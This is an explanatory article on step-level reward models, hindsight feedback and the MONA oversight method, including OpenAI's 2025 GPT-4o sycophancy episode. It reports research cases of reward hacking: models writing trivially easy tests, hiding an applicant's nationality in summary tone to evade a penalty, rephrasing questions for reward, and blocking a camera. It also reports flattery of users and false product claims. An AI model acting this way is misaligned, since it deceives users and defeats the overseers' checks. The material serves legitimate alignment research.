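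Despite this, Zhang and colleagues found that the one-success rule worked better than any stricter threshold. After they filtered the data, the rule also worked better than using the success rate itself as the label. A correct step may have a low success rate simply because the rest of the problem is hard, so a designer who wants to judge correctness shouldn't penalise the step for that.

Xie and colleagues addressed the first error by having a language model check whether a successful rollout had explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step. They then trained a scoring model in several rounds and replaced labels that differed strongly from its predictions. On the same error-finding test, F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the corrected labels and to 57.4 after further training.

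Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Trained on a larger dataset filtered this way, their 7-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 of 73.5 and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, finally beating the majority vote.

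Human labels do not depend on a particular model's later mistakes. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists this as their advantage and cost as their main drawback.

### Scoring progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score each step of a solution by how much it changes the success rate of a separate model, called the prover, that attempts to finish the solution before and after the step. This change is the step's advantage, Aμ(s, a), where μ is the prover. They argue against scoring steps by correctness because a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer.

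Suppose one step reduces the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in another partial solution raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks steps only by Q keeps the first, even though it lowered the chance of success. The advantages are −0.05 and +0.20, so adding them to the ranking makes the second solution more likely to be kept.

If the prover is the model in training, its advantages add nothing to ordinary training on final answers, which already uses them. If the prover is too strong, it succeeds from almost anywhere, so its success rate is about the same after a useful step as after a useless one. Setlur and colleagues often use a prover that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The gap in success rates between a step with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.3 is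 0.20 for one attempt, 0.42 for four and only 0.03 for 32. In their search experiments, four attempts worked best.

During reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for

Qπ(s, a) + αAμ(s, a)

where π is the model in training. The first part depends on whether the final answer is right, and the second on the progress made in that step alone. Compared with training on final answers only, this needed five to six times fewer samples and raised accuracy by more than 6%. When the researchers used the scores to guide a search, it was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model.

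When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded steps by Q under a strong prover, the model learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing doesn't reduce a strong prover's chance of answering correctly, so every rephrasing got a high score, though its advantage would be about 0. Rewarding an agent for staying next to its goal is the same mistake.

*VeriGate* (2026) gives another reason to keep the check on the final answer. Learned step scores can be biased, and a model can exploit their errors much more easily than it can exploit a reliable check.

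A forecast can also come from ratings of complete answers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a scoring model to predict, at every token, its own score for the finished answer. Given only the first half of each of two answers, the largest version identified the preferred one 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training. When an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply, then partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

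Nikulkov acknowledges that such a score measures the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. On the error-finding test, a version with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 44.9. Zhang and colleagues' largest scorer reached 78.3, but it had step labels and nine times as many parameters.

### The thumbs-up that made ChatGPT flatter people

Maths problems have an answer key, so checking the final answer against it can correct a poor forecast. But a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually rates the advice before finding out whether it was good.

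In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The rollout finished on 25 April, the problem was clear by the 27th, and the company began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

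The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response.

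In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A thumbs-up can be a sincere sign that someone liked an answer, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of whether the answer helped them.

The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

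### Judging after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking people to rate advice after they have seen what it leads to. They are concerned that an answer can influence the forecast on which its rating depends. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising expectations.

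In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer acts on the advice and a language model generates the outcome, which the evaluator sees before giving feedback. The simulator doesn't receive the assistant's answer as evidence about the product, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. They argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

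They trained assistants to give three kinds of advice, with another language model playing the customer and evaluator. When the evaluator gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training but the advice became less useful. When it gave feedback in hindsight, both satisfaction and usefulness improved.

Two hundred people then each tried one of two shopping assistants, asking it about products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

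| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to anyone who collects immediate ratings, because it shows almost no sign of the large differences in the other three rows. The usefulness score is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

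The experiment suits hindsight well because each product either has the required feature or doesn't, the researchers know which, and the customer finds out immediately. But the consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear and have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

Hindsight can also make people judge luck instead of the quality of a decision, as in the earlier gamble. Averaging ratings over many simulated outcomes would reduce this problem, as long as the simulator's probabilities are accurate.

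### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make nearly the opposite proposal. They want people to judge actions before the consequences, because an agent that learns from consequences may find ways to manipulate them. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, picks the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Because the agent has γ = 0, it accounts for the future only through the overseer's approval. It gains nothing from an action that prepares a trick for later unless the overseer approves of that action.

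In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. It received one score for the validity of the tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which even a bad program could pass. MONA used the same scores but didn't give the first step credit for success in the second. The model trained with MONA had a lower total score, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

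In another test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. Nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision in this artificial dataset. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. MONA prevented this, but made the decisions less accurate by the dataset's standard. The results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment.

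The approval must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a separate, unchanging model that read the summary. The model in training learned to influence those decisions through tone, and nationality affected the loans again. Rollout labels for reasoning steps also depend on how a model continues, so they are a poor source of approval for this purpose.

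This is also why Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight ratings for very capable future systems. They worry that a series of actions can distort an outcome, whereas Liang and colleagues are concerned about one persuasive answer distorting a forecast. MONA doesn't stop a sycophantic answer from earning approval in a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with better ways of evaluating individual actions. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction has the opposite weakness, since a model could learn to earn that satisfaction over many conversations in ways that don't benefit the user.

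Like other greedy agents, a MONA agent repeats its overseer's consistent mistakes. Because it is trained on immediate approval, it also loses the chance to learn from surprises. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant.

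One experiment tested the effect of an overseer's poor foresight in a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw the box go in, so an agent could block the camera and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did what the researchers wanted. As the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to complete the task reliably, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results. The approval came from the value function of a well-behaved policy, so the test doesn't cover an overseer with a consistent misconception.

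Overseers don't need to know how to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be enough for them to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without watching it do so. An overseer could also ask a research team or a prediction market for a better forecast. This is risky because traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary and so reward the agent for hiding the nationality.

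Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most such tricks. They consider it most useful where outcome measures are unreliable and a hidden failure would be unacceptable, since losing some unexpectedly good strategies may be acceptable in those cases.
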